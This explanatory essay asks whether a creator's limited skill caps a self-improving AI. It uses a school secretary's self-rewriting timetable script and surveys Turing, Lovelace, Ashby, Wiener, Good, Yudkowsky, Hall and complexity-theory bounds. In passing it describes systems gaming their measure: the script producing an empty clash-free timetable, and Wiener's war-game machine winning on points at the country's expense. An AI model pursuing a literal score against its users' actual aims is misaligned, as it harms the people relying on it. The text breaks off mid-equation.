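# Does a creator's lack of skill limit a self-improving AI system?

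## What the question asks

A self-improving AI system is a computer program that changes itself so that it performs better. People who doubt that such a system could become very capable often argue that an amateur will make an amateurish program. The usual reply is that a system able to improve itself soon surpasses its first author's abilities. Doubters usually answer that the system still needs other people's engineering and machines, and somebody to keep those machines running. These arguments concern different contributions to the system, and one small example is enough to distinguish them.

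### A script that rewrites itself

Suppose a school secretary with little programming skill wants a weekly timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. She writes a program of perhaps forty lines that does this badly. She then adds a few lines that send the program's own text over the internet to a commercial AI model and ask for a better version. Her computer runs each new version on last year's lists of teachers and rooms and counts the clashes. If there are fewer than before, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle repeats. If she leaves it running overnight, the program may have gone through two hundred versions by morning, and she may be unable to follow a line of the latest.

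Most of the ability in this arrangement comes from the model, a neural network made up of a very large number of simple arithmetic operations, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A company sets those numbers through training, in which a program feeds the network a passage of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later rounds, the network attempts tasks and the program adjusts the numbers based on a score. Compute is the processing power used for training and, in smaller amounts, for every later request to the model. More compute, better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets have driven the recent advances, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI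 Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a report by over 100 experts.

Everything else in the script is ordinary code. Programmers call the code around a model its harness. It determines what text the model receives, what happens to the answer, which tools the model can use and what carries over from one round to the next. In the secretary's case, only the harness changes overnight, while the model's billions of numbers stay as the company left them. Her original forty lines are the seed, which is the system before it has changed itself. The clash count is the verifier, meaning whatever determines whether a proposed change is an improvement. Other systems use a game result, a set of tests or a human judge.

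Many people contributed to the secretary's system. She chose the goal and wrote the verifier and the seed, though after a few rounds most of the harness is the model's output. The model came from a company with a large research staff, which drew on the writing of millions of people. Chip designers, factories and the operators of a data centre provided the hardware. The word "creator" is clearest when it means only the person or team that starts the system, here the secretary, and the others are named separately. Otherwise the question changes halfway through an argument. In this sense of the word, the system outdoes its creator on the first evening, but largely because she has rented a model that programs better than she does. If "creator" instead means everybody whose work went in, a system that cannot exceed its creator could still improve until it matched the pooled skill of a good part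 of humanity.

The British mathematician Alan Turing faced the same difficulty in a 1953 essay on chess. He imagined a program that searched for new combinations of moves and found one that interested its programmer, and he wondered who should get the credit. He compared the case to a Defence Minister who orders research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the minister or the inventor should get the credit for the shield. The secretary is in roughly the minister's position, since she gave an order and can tell whether the result works.

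A creator's skill at stating what she wants can limit a self-improving system even where her skill at programming does not. Suppose her system works overnight on a school timetable, and her verifier counts clashes but doesn't check that every class gets its hours. A timetable with no lessons has no clashes, so the system may produce an empty grid even though every part of it ran as written.

### Skill at the task and skill at building

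Playing chess well is a different skill from writing a program that plays chess well or learns to. Turing's essay describes a case where the two seem linked. He wrote out rules for choosing a move: look at every move and reply, follow captures further, add up the pieces that remain (a pawn counts 1, a queen 10) and take the line with the best balance. The rules lost to a weak player, by checkmate on the 29th move. Turing called them a caricature of his own play because they produced oversights very like his, and he granted that this might seem to support the view that nobody can program a machine to play better than they play themselves.

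He still thought the view was false. He compared it to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself, which ordinary experience also supports but which has a few exceptions. In chess, a machine's speed might let it apply the same rules one move further ahead than a person could in the same time, and so beat the person who wrote them. He thought this advantage was modest, since counting thirty possible moves might take a man 45 seconds and the machine one second.

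Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows more clearly that people can have one of the two skills without the other. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) consider what would have happened if the programmers had typed in a move for every position. There are far too many positions, but even with time for all of them, the machine would have played only as well as its programmers, who were not world champions. They instead gave it a way to work out where moves lead, so they could no longer predict what it would play.

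This refutes a crude version of the doubt, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program had done decades before when it learned to beat him. It does little to resolve the secretary's case. Deep Blue's makers were worse at chess than Deep Blue, but they were very good at building chess computers. Turing had expected as much, writing that the better the standard of play, the more complex the machine "and the more ingenious perhaps the designer". The secretary can neither draw up a good timetable by hand nor write a program that will. She does have access to a model that can build one, but whether access can replace skill is a harder question than whether a program can outperform its programmer.

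### What a system can reach, and how fast

A limit on what a system can ever do is different from a limit on how quickly or cheaply it gets there, and arguments about self-improvement often confuse the two. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, separated them by imagining a program exactly as intelligent as a person, with no power to improve itself, run ten years later on hardware of the same price. By Hall's extrapolation, it would run a thousand times as fast, so it could read an average book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. The extra speed would not expand the range of things it can learn. Hall's contrasting example is a chimpanzee, which will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long it works.

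*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) similarly distinguishes three ways a program can change itself. Some programs rewrite their own code without performing any better, as a computer virus does to escape detection. Others tune themselves and improve, usually with diminishing returns. In recursive self-improvement, each improved version makes the next improvement and is better at making it. Buying more memory does not qualify under Yampolskiy's definition, because it does not make the system better at improving itself. The system would have to design a faster kind of memory or find a new algorithm.

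His example of a process that stalls is a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Extra hardware would not help, because the program has already made every improvement its method can find. A more skilled creator might have given it a better method, so the creator may be partly responsible, but it is also possible that every method eventually stops finding improvements. Many researchers came to believe that every method does. Hall reports that they called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", after decades in which one learning program after another stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. He accepted their conclusion about those programs but doubted that it applied to all possible ones.

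In the timetable script, a small budget limits speed because it allows fewer rounds a night. The verifier that ignores missing lessons sets a ceiling, since no number of extra rounds will repair it. The boundary between the two kinds of limit is not perfectly sharp, because an improvement that would take a thousand years of computing is out of reach in practice even if it is possible in principle.

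### The claims and where they came from

The oldest version of the doubt concerns Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose mechanical computer controlled by punched cards, which nobody finished building. The standard account of the engine began as Luigi Menabrea's French report of lectures that Babbage gave in Turin. Ada Lovelace translated the report in 1843 and added long Notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage. In one of them she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it ..."

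Lovelace's point was narrower than the claim later readers have taken from it, that a machine cannot outdo its maker. She also observed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations to go through. Her example was the motion of the moon. Human calculators had produced rival values for about 295 of the quantities involved, and only 101 of them agreed exactly. The engine would have removed the errors of calculation. Lovelace therefore thought the engine was limited to procedures people know how to specify, so the limit is their skill at building.

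That is also where it is hardest to answer the creator-limit claim, that a system cannot become more capable than its creator's skill allows. On this view, a program's method comes from its creator. If the program changes that method, it does so using another method that also came from the creator, as did the standard for telling good changes from bad. The creator must understand learning to write a program that learns, and must be able to recognise a good result to write a test that selects for one. The program may still calculate faster than its creator or win at chess against them, but it cannot improve beyond what they knew how to set up.

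Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can learn, the engine could have imitated that machine, given enough storage and speed. He also thought people underrate what follows from instructions they already understand, because they wrongly assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once.

Turing guessed that a program able to hold a convincing conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler "child machine", a program that simulates a child's mind, and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one such program, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing likened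 this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Lovelace's formula seemed strange to Turing. His own evidence was slight, since he had taught only one child machine a few things and admitted that his method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

Turing's child machine corresponds closely to the seed in the timetable example, and the experimenter's judgement to the verifier. Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. The secretary's clash count likewise returns very little information in each round, so nearly all the programming knowledge in the script after two hundred versions must have come from the model rather than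 from her.

In Turing's scheme, a person still designs each new child machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) proposed that machines could do the designing. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people had managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, it should be able to design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

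In its strongest form, the reply from self-improvement is that the creator needs only enough skill to get a system to the point where it is a better builder than the creator. After that, the creator's shortcomings no longer limit the system. Reaching that point may be very hard, and Good himself thought it would take a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought. The argument also doesn't establish how many rounds of improvement would follow or how large each would be. Half a century later, Yampolskiy still described the field's fundamental open problem as whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

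The dependence claim starts from a different fact, which is that a self-improving system stays limited by outside engineering, hardware and maintenance, whoever began it. The secretary's script runs on a rented model, which its provider can reprice, replace or withdraw. The script will eventually run out of improvements that the model can suggest, and going further means training a better model, which takes compute, data and research staff. Programs that now rewrite their own code have not perfected their software, but even a system that had would still run on chips that other people make and replace when they fail.

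The reply from self-improvement is about the creator, while the dependence claim is about everyone else, so the two don't conflict. By morning the system may have produced timetables the secretary could not have drawn up, using code she could not have written, and at nine o'clock it may stop because the payment on her account has failed. A strong version of the dependence claim weakens the creator-limit claim, because the more of the system's ability comes from other people's models and machines, the less the secretary's programming skill matters.

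## Arguments about whether a maker can build something better than itself

The rented model complicates the secretary's case, because most of her system's ability existed before she began. Several writers have considered a simpler case, in which the maker must build something better than itself without borrowing anyone else's intelligence. People suspected this was impossible long before computers existed. The argument from design infers a God from the intricacy of living things, on the principle that a made thing cannot show more design than its maker put into it. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of the collected papers of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, calls this principle only allegedly self-evident. Ashby thought it was false and used chess to argue against it.

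### The bad player and his champion son

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) allowed that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", and added that an irritated designer could easily weaken its play. But a machine might win only because it calculates further ahead. Ashby set such machines aside in a 1952 talk at one of the Macy conferences, a series of small meetings in New York for engineers, mathematicians and people who studied the mind. He wanted to know whether a machine could have better judgement than its designer.

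Ashby's argument starts with a designer who is a mediocre chess player. The designer could give the machine rules that exclude moves he thinks are bad, but he is wrong about some of the best moves. If he thinks that giving up a queen is always a blunder, his machine will never find the queen sacrifices that win games for champions. The more of his judgement he builds in, the more he limits the machine to his own standard. He should therefore give it a source of random variety wide enough to include a champion's moves, and a way to keep whatever leads to wins and drop whatever leads to losses. Ashby compared him to a father who plays badly and wants his son to become a champion. If the father drills the boy in his own ideas, he passes on his mistakes, so he does better to let the boy play and learn from the results.

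Two engineers at the meeting, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected between them that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do just as well. Both objections are correct. A stream of random moves contains no information about chess. Suppose also that one of N ways of playing is good, and that trying a way shows whether it is the good one. Trying them in order takes (N + 1)/2 trials on average, about half the N trials needed on average when picking at random, with repeats.

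Ashby's conclusion still holds, because it doesn't depend on the random source. A machine that went through every way of playing in order would also reach the champion's, and a designer who could list them all still wouldn't know which were good. The machine learns that from the results of its games, which the designer never had. Each win, draw or loss provides at most about 1.6 bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers), but the results keep coming, and their total isn't limited by what the designer knew. The editor's introduction draws a similar conclusion from a paper Ashby published on the question, saying that the true designer of such a machine is its builder and the environment that sends it information, taken together.

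Chess is an unusually easy case, because a beginner can recognise checkmate as reliably as a champion can. The designer in Ashby's story is bad at choosing moves but good at judging results, so the story can't show what happens when a designer is bad at both.

### Choosing what will do the choosing

Ashby returned to the question in his 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He responded to a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can.

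Ashby began by arguing that ideas are easy to produce. A child doodling symbols might by chance write a correct equation from trigonometry. Ashby calculated that a suitable code could express that equation in 73 binary digits, and that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a series of left and right turns, produce those digits over a hundred thousand times a second. The air isn't doing mathematics, because it produces false equations just as readily. Ashby thought people admire geniuses for the wrong reason, since geniuses produce no more ideas than a noisy radio valve does but are very good at rejecting bad ones.

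If intelligence is selection, the critic is claiming that nobody can get more selection out of a machine than they put in. Ashby compared this to what a medieval engineer might have said about levers and pulleys, that no machine gives out more work than the man driving it puts in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort in shovelling coal releases the much larger energy in the coal. In the same way, a gardener only has to select a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil.

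Ashby's numerical example is a man who needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. The man's assistant then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, so a one-bit choice has led to a selection nearly sixteen times as large. The example works less well than Ashby intended, however, because the assistant can do this only if the telephone company has already done most of the selecting by printing the names next to the numbers.

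Ashby's better example was a machine he had built, the homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that disturbed one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its internal settings until they did. It had about 300,000 combinations of settings to draw on, taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby had specified what counted as settled, but he hadn't foreseen which combinations would achieve it.

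He admitted that such a search might take too long to be useful. If a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred possible settings each, there are 10^2000 combinations to test as whole solutions, and even a machine that tried a million every microsecond would take far too long. If the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. A combination lock is easy to open for the same reason if each dial clicks at the right number.

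Ashby described several other ways to shorten a search. One is to search a model instead of the real thing. The astronomers who discovered Neptune worked out on paper which position would explain the oddities in the orbit of Uranus, which was much quicker than sweeping the sky with a telescope. A searcher can also use what people have learned from similar problems. But somebody has to know which model to use, or that the problem can be divided into parts, so the designer's skill matters again. It largely determines whether the search takes a day or longer than the age of the universe.

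### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought the public was dangerously complacent. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

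Wiener's evidence was the checkers-playing machines developed at IBM. The simplest game machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning machine periodically uses recorded games to calculate which weights would have best separated wins from losses, then plays on with those weights. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines were markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed them.

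Wiener pointed out that the list of factors was rigid. The programmer chose what the machine could consider, and the machine decided only how much weight to give each factor. If an important feature of the board wasn't on the list, the machine couldn't learn to consider it through practice. The machines were also clumsy at finishing games they were winning, because their programs used the same strategy throughout, and an almost empty board calls for a different one. A machine could therefore outplay its creator and still be limited by the creator's design. Wiener thought the remedy was to let the machine work out a separate policy for the endgame, which again requires somebody to notice the problem and change the design.

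Wiener worried more about people losing control of machines than about losing to them at checkers. People might in principle understand everything a machine did, but understand it too late. For example, a factory told to maximise production could fill its owner's warehouses with bottles he can't sell before he notices. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

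Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program had learned to beat him, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as writing that "a machine is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also quotes his claim that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

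Taken alone, that last clause looks like the creator-limit claim, which is surprising given who made it. Good (1962) recalls that people at computing conferences kept making the same point, that a computer does only what its program tells it to, except when it goes wrong. Good adds that computers went wrong very often in those days but never did anything intelligent as a result.

Samuel can hardly have meant that a program cannot outplay its programmer, since he gave his own program a procedure for learning from games and it came to play checkers better than he did. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the procedure and the games together, his principle is true but sets no limit on how good the program can become. If it covers only what the programmer knew about checkers, Samuel's own program is a counterexample.

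Samuel's later writing confirms that he was not sceptical about what machines could do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described AI as a serious attempt to handle problems that people ought to delegate to machines but that still seemed to need human intelligence. Nearly twenty years later he reviewed a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener argued that computers were too crude compared with the brain to take over the work of translators or file clerks. Samuel (1981) replied that information processing had become the computer's main use, and that he expected computers to enter many of the fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. But he agreed with Wiener's 1952 view that the danger from machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not an independent will. He called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid, and complained that people who shared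 them were blaming the computer for human failings.

The two men therefore agreed that a machine can become more capable than the person who programs it. They disagreed about whether that person stays in charge, though less than their tone suggests. Wiener's war machine has no will of its own and pursues the wrong goal because people gave it that goal. Samuel would have blamed the people, and Wiener would have pointed out that the country was still in ruins. On either account, the machine can become far better than its maker at the task, but it does not improve on how well the maker stated the goal.

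### A maker with no skill at all

Natural selection is a more extreme case than Ashby's mediocre chess player, because it has no knowledge of anything. Organisms reproduce with small random differences, and the differences that help them survive and breed become more common. Over billions of years this process has produced eyes, wings and the brains of chess champions. Ashby wrote that the formal similarity between Darwinian selection and his own problem-solving machine could not be closer.

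In 1868 Robert Beverley MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of absolute wisdom. According to the theory, he wrote, a perfect and beautiful machine can come about although "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie thought this absurd and called it a strange inversion of reasoning. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, accepts MacKenzie's description as accurate but sees no absurdity in it. He adds that Turing made a parallel discovery, since a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Durusau (2014), in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, excerpts a later essay in which Dennett called the older view a "trickle-down" theory of creation, where every made thing comes from something more exalted, and Darwin's a "bubble-up" theory.

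Evolution is a conclusive counterexample to the claim that a maker can never produce anything more capable than itself. It is much weaker evidence that an unskilled person's program will become very capable, partly because evolution has had so many trials. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, mentions an estimate that 10^44 creatures have lived on Earth. A computer that tested a billion candidates a second would need about 3 × 10^27 years to test as many. Evolution wasted most of its trials and was not directed at producing intelligence, so a better-directed search might need far fewer, but nobody knows how many fewer.

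The quality of the test matters as well. An organism has to find food, survive the weather, resist disease and compete with others of its kind, and this test gets harder as its rivals and predators improve. Nobody had to write that test, but the maker of a self-improving program usually has to write one, and the program will get good at whatever it measures. The evidence from evolution is also biased, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent life, even if it fails to do so on nearly every other planet.

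Dennett contrasted evolution with human design by comparing a termite mound, built without a plan, to Antoni Gaudí's similarly shaped church in Barcelona. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this contrast rejects a far-sighted designer in nature but accepts one for human works. If the objection is right, human skill consists largely of results kept from earlier trials, and an amateur who gets access to those results gains some of that skill. This is plausible for crafts that developed over centuries, but less so for a new machine with thousands of parts that works the first time.

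### Einstein's mother

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, rejects the argument that a maker must have been clever enough because the result came from it. He calls this the sophistry that Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist. A single self-copying molecule in a tidal pool may have led to every forest on Earth, and the forests were in some sense implicit in it, but they can do a great deal that the molecule could not.

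*Building Something Smarter* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a maker can build something better than itself, just as people build steam shovels that lift more than they can. As with the chess computer Deep Blue, the builder needs only a process that finds good answers. The builder can't predict which answers the process will find, but can predict that they will be good by a standard the builder understands. This requires the builder to have such a standard and some reason to think the process will meet it.

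Yudkowsky therefore disagreed with Ashby about where the intelligence in a design comes from. If an engineer tests four promising designs and keeps the best, the test contributes at most two bits of selection, because it picks one out of four. The rest of the selection came from the thinking that found four promising designs among all the useless ones. Similarly, the school secretary's 200 decisions to keep or discard a version contribute at most 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of ordinary computer text, and the model had to supply the rest.

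This understates the value of testing in one respect, because the engineer's thinking relies on other people's earlier tests, such as measurements of how strong steel is or how air flows over a wing. A reader discussing *Building Something Smarter* added that a final test tells the builder whether the best attempt is good enough to trust. Still, Yudkowsky's arithmetic explains why unskilled makers succeed through either an enormous number of trials or somebody else's good proposals.

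### A threshold for the maker

A more careful doubter can accept all of this and still say that only some makers can build something better than themselves. Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, makes this argument in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Most made things, such as puppets, are less than their makers, and he calls the exceptions "up-creation". A frog has some intelligence, but nobody expects it to write a program that catches flies, let alone one that plays chess. A chimpanzee probably couldn't either. Kelly infers that a mind needs a certain density before it can create a better one. He says people assume humanity has reached that density mostly because they can vaguely imagine a mind greater than their own, but imagining such a mind is much easier than making it.

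Kelly found the evidence that humans can create something better than themselves bleak. The only encouraging example he accepted was Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, and he discounted even that because Kasparov had found one of its moves so brilliant that he suspected a human player was behind it. This was an odd reason, since Deep Blue's programmers were nowhere near good enough at chess to find a move that would unsettle the world champion. Kelly's assessment is also badly out of date, as programs have now surpassed their makers at far more than chess. Only his warning still holds, that success so far doesn't prove that every possible mind is within reach. He called the belief that they all are an act of faith.

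Evolution is a problem for the comparison with the frog, as Kelly half acknowledges by calling it a very dumb process. Natural selection has less mind than a frog, yet it produced chess players, which a frog never will. So how much mind the maker has cannot be all that matters. A maker can do without understanding if it has enough trials and a demanding test, but one with a single lifetime has to understand enough to set up the test and avoid most of the useless trials. If there is a threshold, it must therefore depend on how many trials the maker can run and how good the available proposals already are. That also makes the threshold a poor measure of one person, and Kelly himself credits humanity with the necessary intelligence only collectively.

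In his review of the "bootstrap fallacy", Hall asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learner can improve itself without limit, and called that level universality. This is a stronger condition than being able to build an equal. If people build a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another like it, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the machine can build anything better.

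Hall gave three reasons for thinking that no such level exists. Every animal that learns reaches a ceiling, and people may be no different, since they learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding. The record of AI research was also discouraging. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, listed self-improvement among seven topics for study. Half a century later, programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their programmers had defined, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Eurisko, a program that could alter its own rules, came closer than most but then stopped making progress.

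His remaining reason concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some explanations over others before it has seen the evidence. Every learner needs one because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules. A learner with a strong bias learns quickly but only a narrow range of things, while one with a weak bias takes too long on any problem of realistic size. Ashby's dilemma is a specific case of this trade-off, since the bad player's rules are a strong bias that excludes the best moves, and random variety is a bias so weak that the search may never end.

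Hall countered that similar reasoning would have ruled out things that exist. Living cells reproduce themselves, but an engineer might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible because no factory can do it. The mathematician John von Neumann studied self-reproducing machines to learn how machines could get past a barrier of complexity. By similar reasoning, evolution should have stalled with single-celled life, because more complex organisms can vary in many more ways, which makes the search for improvements harder. Evolution continued, so something must keep that search manageable. Hall hoped that programmers could identify it and copy it.

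Hall also thought that the gap between people and other apes was too large to be a matter of degree. There were about 100,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than those of modern humans, but by his account their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. He concluded that modern humans had acquired a general ability to learn that the others lacked. Hall admitted that some of his information on Neanderthals was old. A species can also outcompete another without having unlimited abilities.

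Hall found science the most convincing example. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may cling to a wrong idea for life, but science as a whole has replaced one framework with another for centuries and shows no obvious upper limit. This also answers the argument from inductive bias, because a community can contain people with many different biases, and eventually one of those biases fits the problem. Hall reasoned that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a scientist, they can build a community of such machines.

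From this he concluded that universality is possible and that science is an example of it. His evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a process that hasn't stopped yet may still stop, and science has grown by recruiting more people and buying better instruments as well as by improving its methods. But his argument makes it unlikely that a fixed ceiling lies just above the ability of a single human maker.

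Hall suspected that the average person falls slightly short of universality on their own, and that research scientists, roughly one person in a hundred, come closer. He thought a self-improving system would need a community of machines working at the level of research scientists to take off. He expected this to take a long time, partly because he thought the first AI systems of human ability would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about programming, which AI systems learned early. The need for a real community may be a more lasting obstacle, since Hall's argument depends on scientists who are wrong in different ways, and a thousand copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots.

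## What mathematics says about programs that improve without outside help

A closed loop is self-improvement that receives no information from outside the system, as when a thousand copies of one model have nothing to read and nobody to correct them. Several theorems apply to closed loops. They are correct, but most of them limit something other than ability, and the author's skill appears in almost none of them. They therefore give less support than they seem to for the long-held suspicion that a closed loop must get nowhere because it can only rearrange what its author put in.

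### How much a sealed program can add to itself

The best-known argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. A million zeros have a very small K, because "print a million zeros" is a short instruction. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no description much shorter than the full list will reproduce them. K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount.

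Take a program p that rewrites itself, receives no input and uses no random numbers. Everything it will ever do follows from its text. To specify the version it reaches after n rounds, it is enough to give p, the number n and a fixed instruction to run p for n rounds and print the current version. Together these make a program that prints that version, and the shortest such program cannot be longer. Therefore

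K(version n) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c

where c is the length of the fixed instruction and doesn't depend on p or n. Writing n in binary takes about log2 n digits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

If a seed of a million incompressible bits runs for a billion rounds, log2 n is just under 30. Marking the end of the number takes about ten more bits by a simple method. Apart from the constant, a billion rewrites therefore add at most about 40 bits, the size of five characters of ordinary computer text. Doubling the seed's complexity would take roughly 2^1,000,000 rounds. A single photograph from outside would add millions of bits, though many of them would be camera noise.

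The programmer Matt Mahoney applied this reasoning to self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a message to the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anybody had a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He excluded outside advice and any test of fitness that the agents hadn't chosen. Three months later, in *A model of RSI*, he said he had written a "rather trivial" program that improved itself, and he offered a draft definition.

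Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* presents Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement. A goal is a function that scores a program's output. Each program in an endless sequence prints the next one when it receives a special input, and each, roughly speaking, outscores the one before when both have run for the same time. A sequence can easily satisfy this definition by improving forever at a worthless task. For example, if the score is the size of the number printed, the first program could print its running time, the second twice its running time, the third three times, and so on. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, and Yampolskiy concluded from this that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

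Mahoney had also listed a stricter claim among the arguments against self-improvement, that a machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, showed that this is false. He imagined a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. It has infinitely many distinct descendants, but only finitely many machines can have a K as low as the first machine's. Some descendant must therefore have a higher K, and the parent of the first such descendant has printed a machine more complex than itself. The increase is tiny, as the bound requires. McCabe (2008), in a reply also titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the counterexample but thought the whole issue was irrelevant. He wrote that a billion PCs have a K not much greater than that of one PC, yet nobody would conclude that they can do only slightly more thinking.

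### Complexity and ability

Yudkowsky made the same objection at greater length in *Complexity and Intelligence*. The bound limits self-improvement only if greater ability requires greater K, and he argued that it doesn't. Adding random bits to a program raises its K as fast as possible without making it more capable. A short program can also produce a great deal. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, then so does the entire history of the universe. A single planet would then have a much higher K than the universe containing it, because a description of the planet must also specify which planet it is.

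His extreme case is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, develops science and spreads between galaxies. By definition, that civilisation and everything it ever learns about mathematics contain about 400 bits of complexity. A human being has far more, because each brain is one of a vast number of possible brains, but would not be better at mathematics than the civilisation.

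Yudkowsky also addressed a more technical argument that a system must take in complexity from outside to solve harder problems. The argument rests on the fact that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A program that decides this correctly for all programs up to a certain size must itself have roughly that much complexity. But this gives only the minimum complexity that a solver needs. It doesn't show that a more complex program solves more, and nearly all complex programs solve nothing. Yudkowsky did accept that some problems would stay out of reach, such as the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long the longest-running program of a given size can run before it stops. This problem becomes hopeless even for quite small sizes.

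The 400-bit civilisation needs an enormous amount of computing, which K does not measure. If a Go program takes its random numbers from a fixed formula, its K after one game against itself and its K after a trillion games differ by only about 40 bits plus small terms, yet it plays noticeably better after the trillion games. In practice, a sealed program's ability depends heavily on how much computing it can do.

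Neglecting time also undermines another argument Mahoney lists, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy presents a version of it as a proof. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then modifies itself and solves it. Because the program made the modification itself, it could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The proof treats "cannot solve it yet" as "can never solve it". By the same reasoning, a pupil who will understand calculus next year understands it already.

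The bound does restrict knowledge of particular facts. If somebody tosses a coin and hides the result, a sealed program cannot find out how it landed by building a cleverer successor. The same is true of facts about protein chemistry or this year's school timetable, unless they follow from something the program already contains. This limit concerns the system's sources of information and has little to do with its author's skill, since an author can add billions of bits to the seed by pasting in an encyclopaedia without having read it.

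The school secretary's overnight script shows how mild the restriction can be. The script, the rented model and last year's lists together form an almost closed system, because the only new input overnight is the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. The timetables still improve, because the system already contained the information needed for a good one and only had to compute it.

### Training a model on its own output

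The same doubt arises when a company trains a new model on text that the old model wrote. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) analyse this in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* using the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem about mutual information. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is made from B alone, it cannot carry more information about A than B does, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot restore a detail that the first copy lost.

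Let X be the truth about some task and Z(t) the model in round t. The model writes training text, and training on that text produces the next model, Z(t+1). Everything in the new model comes from the old one, plus random numbers that have nothing to do with the task. The theorem then gives

I(X; Z(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z(t))

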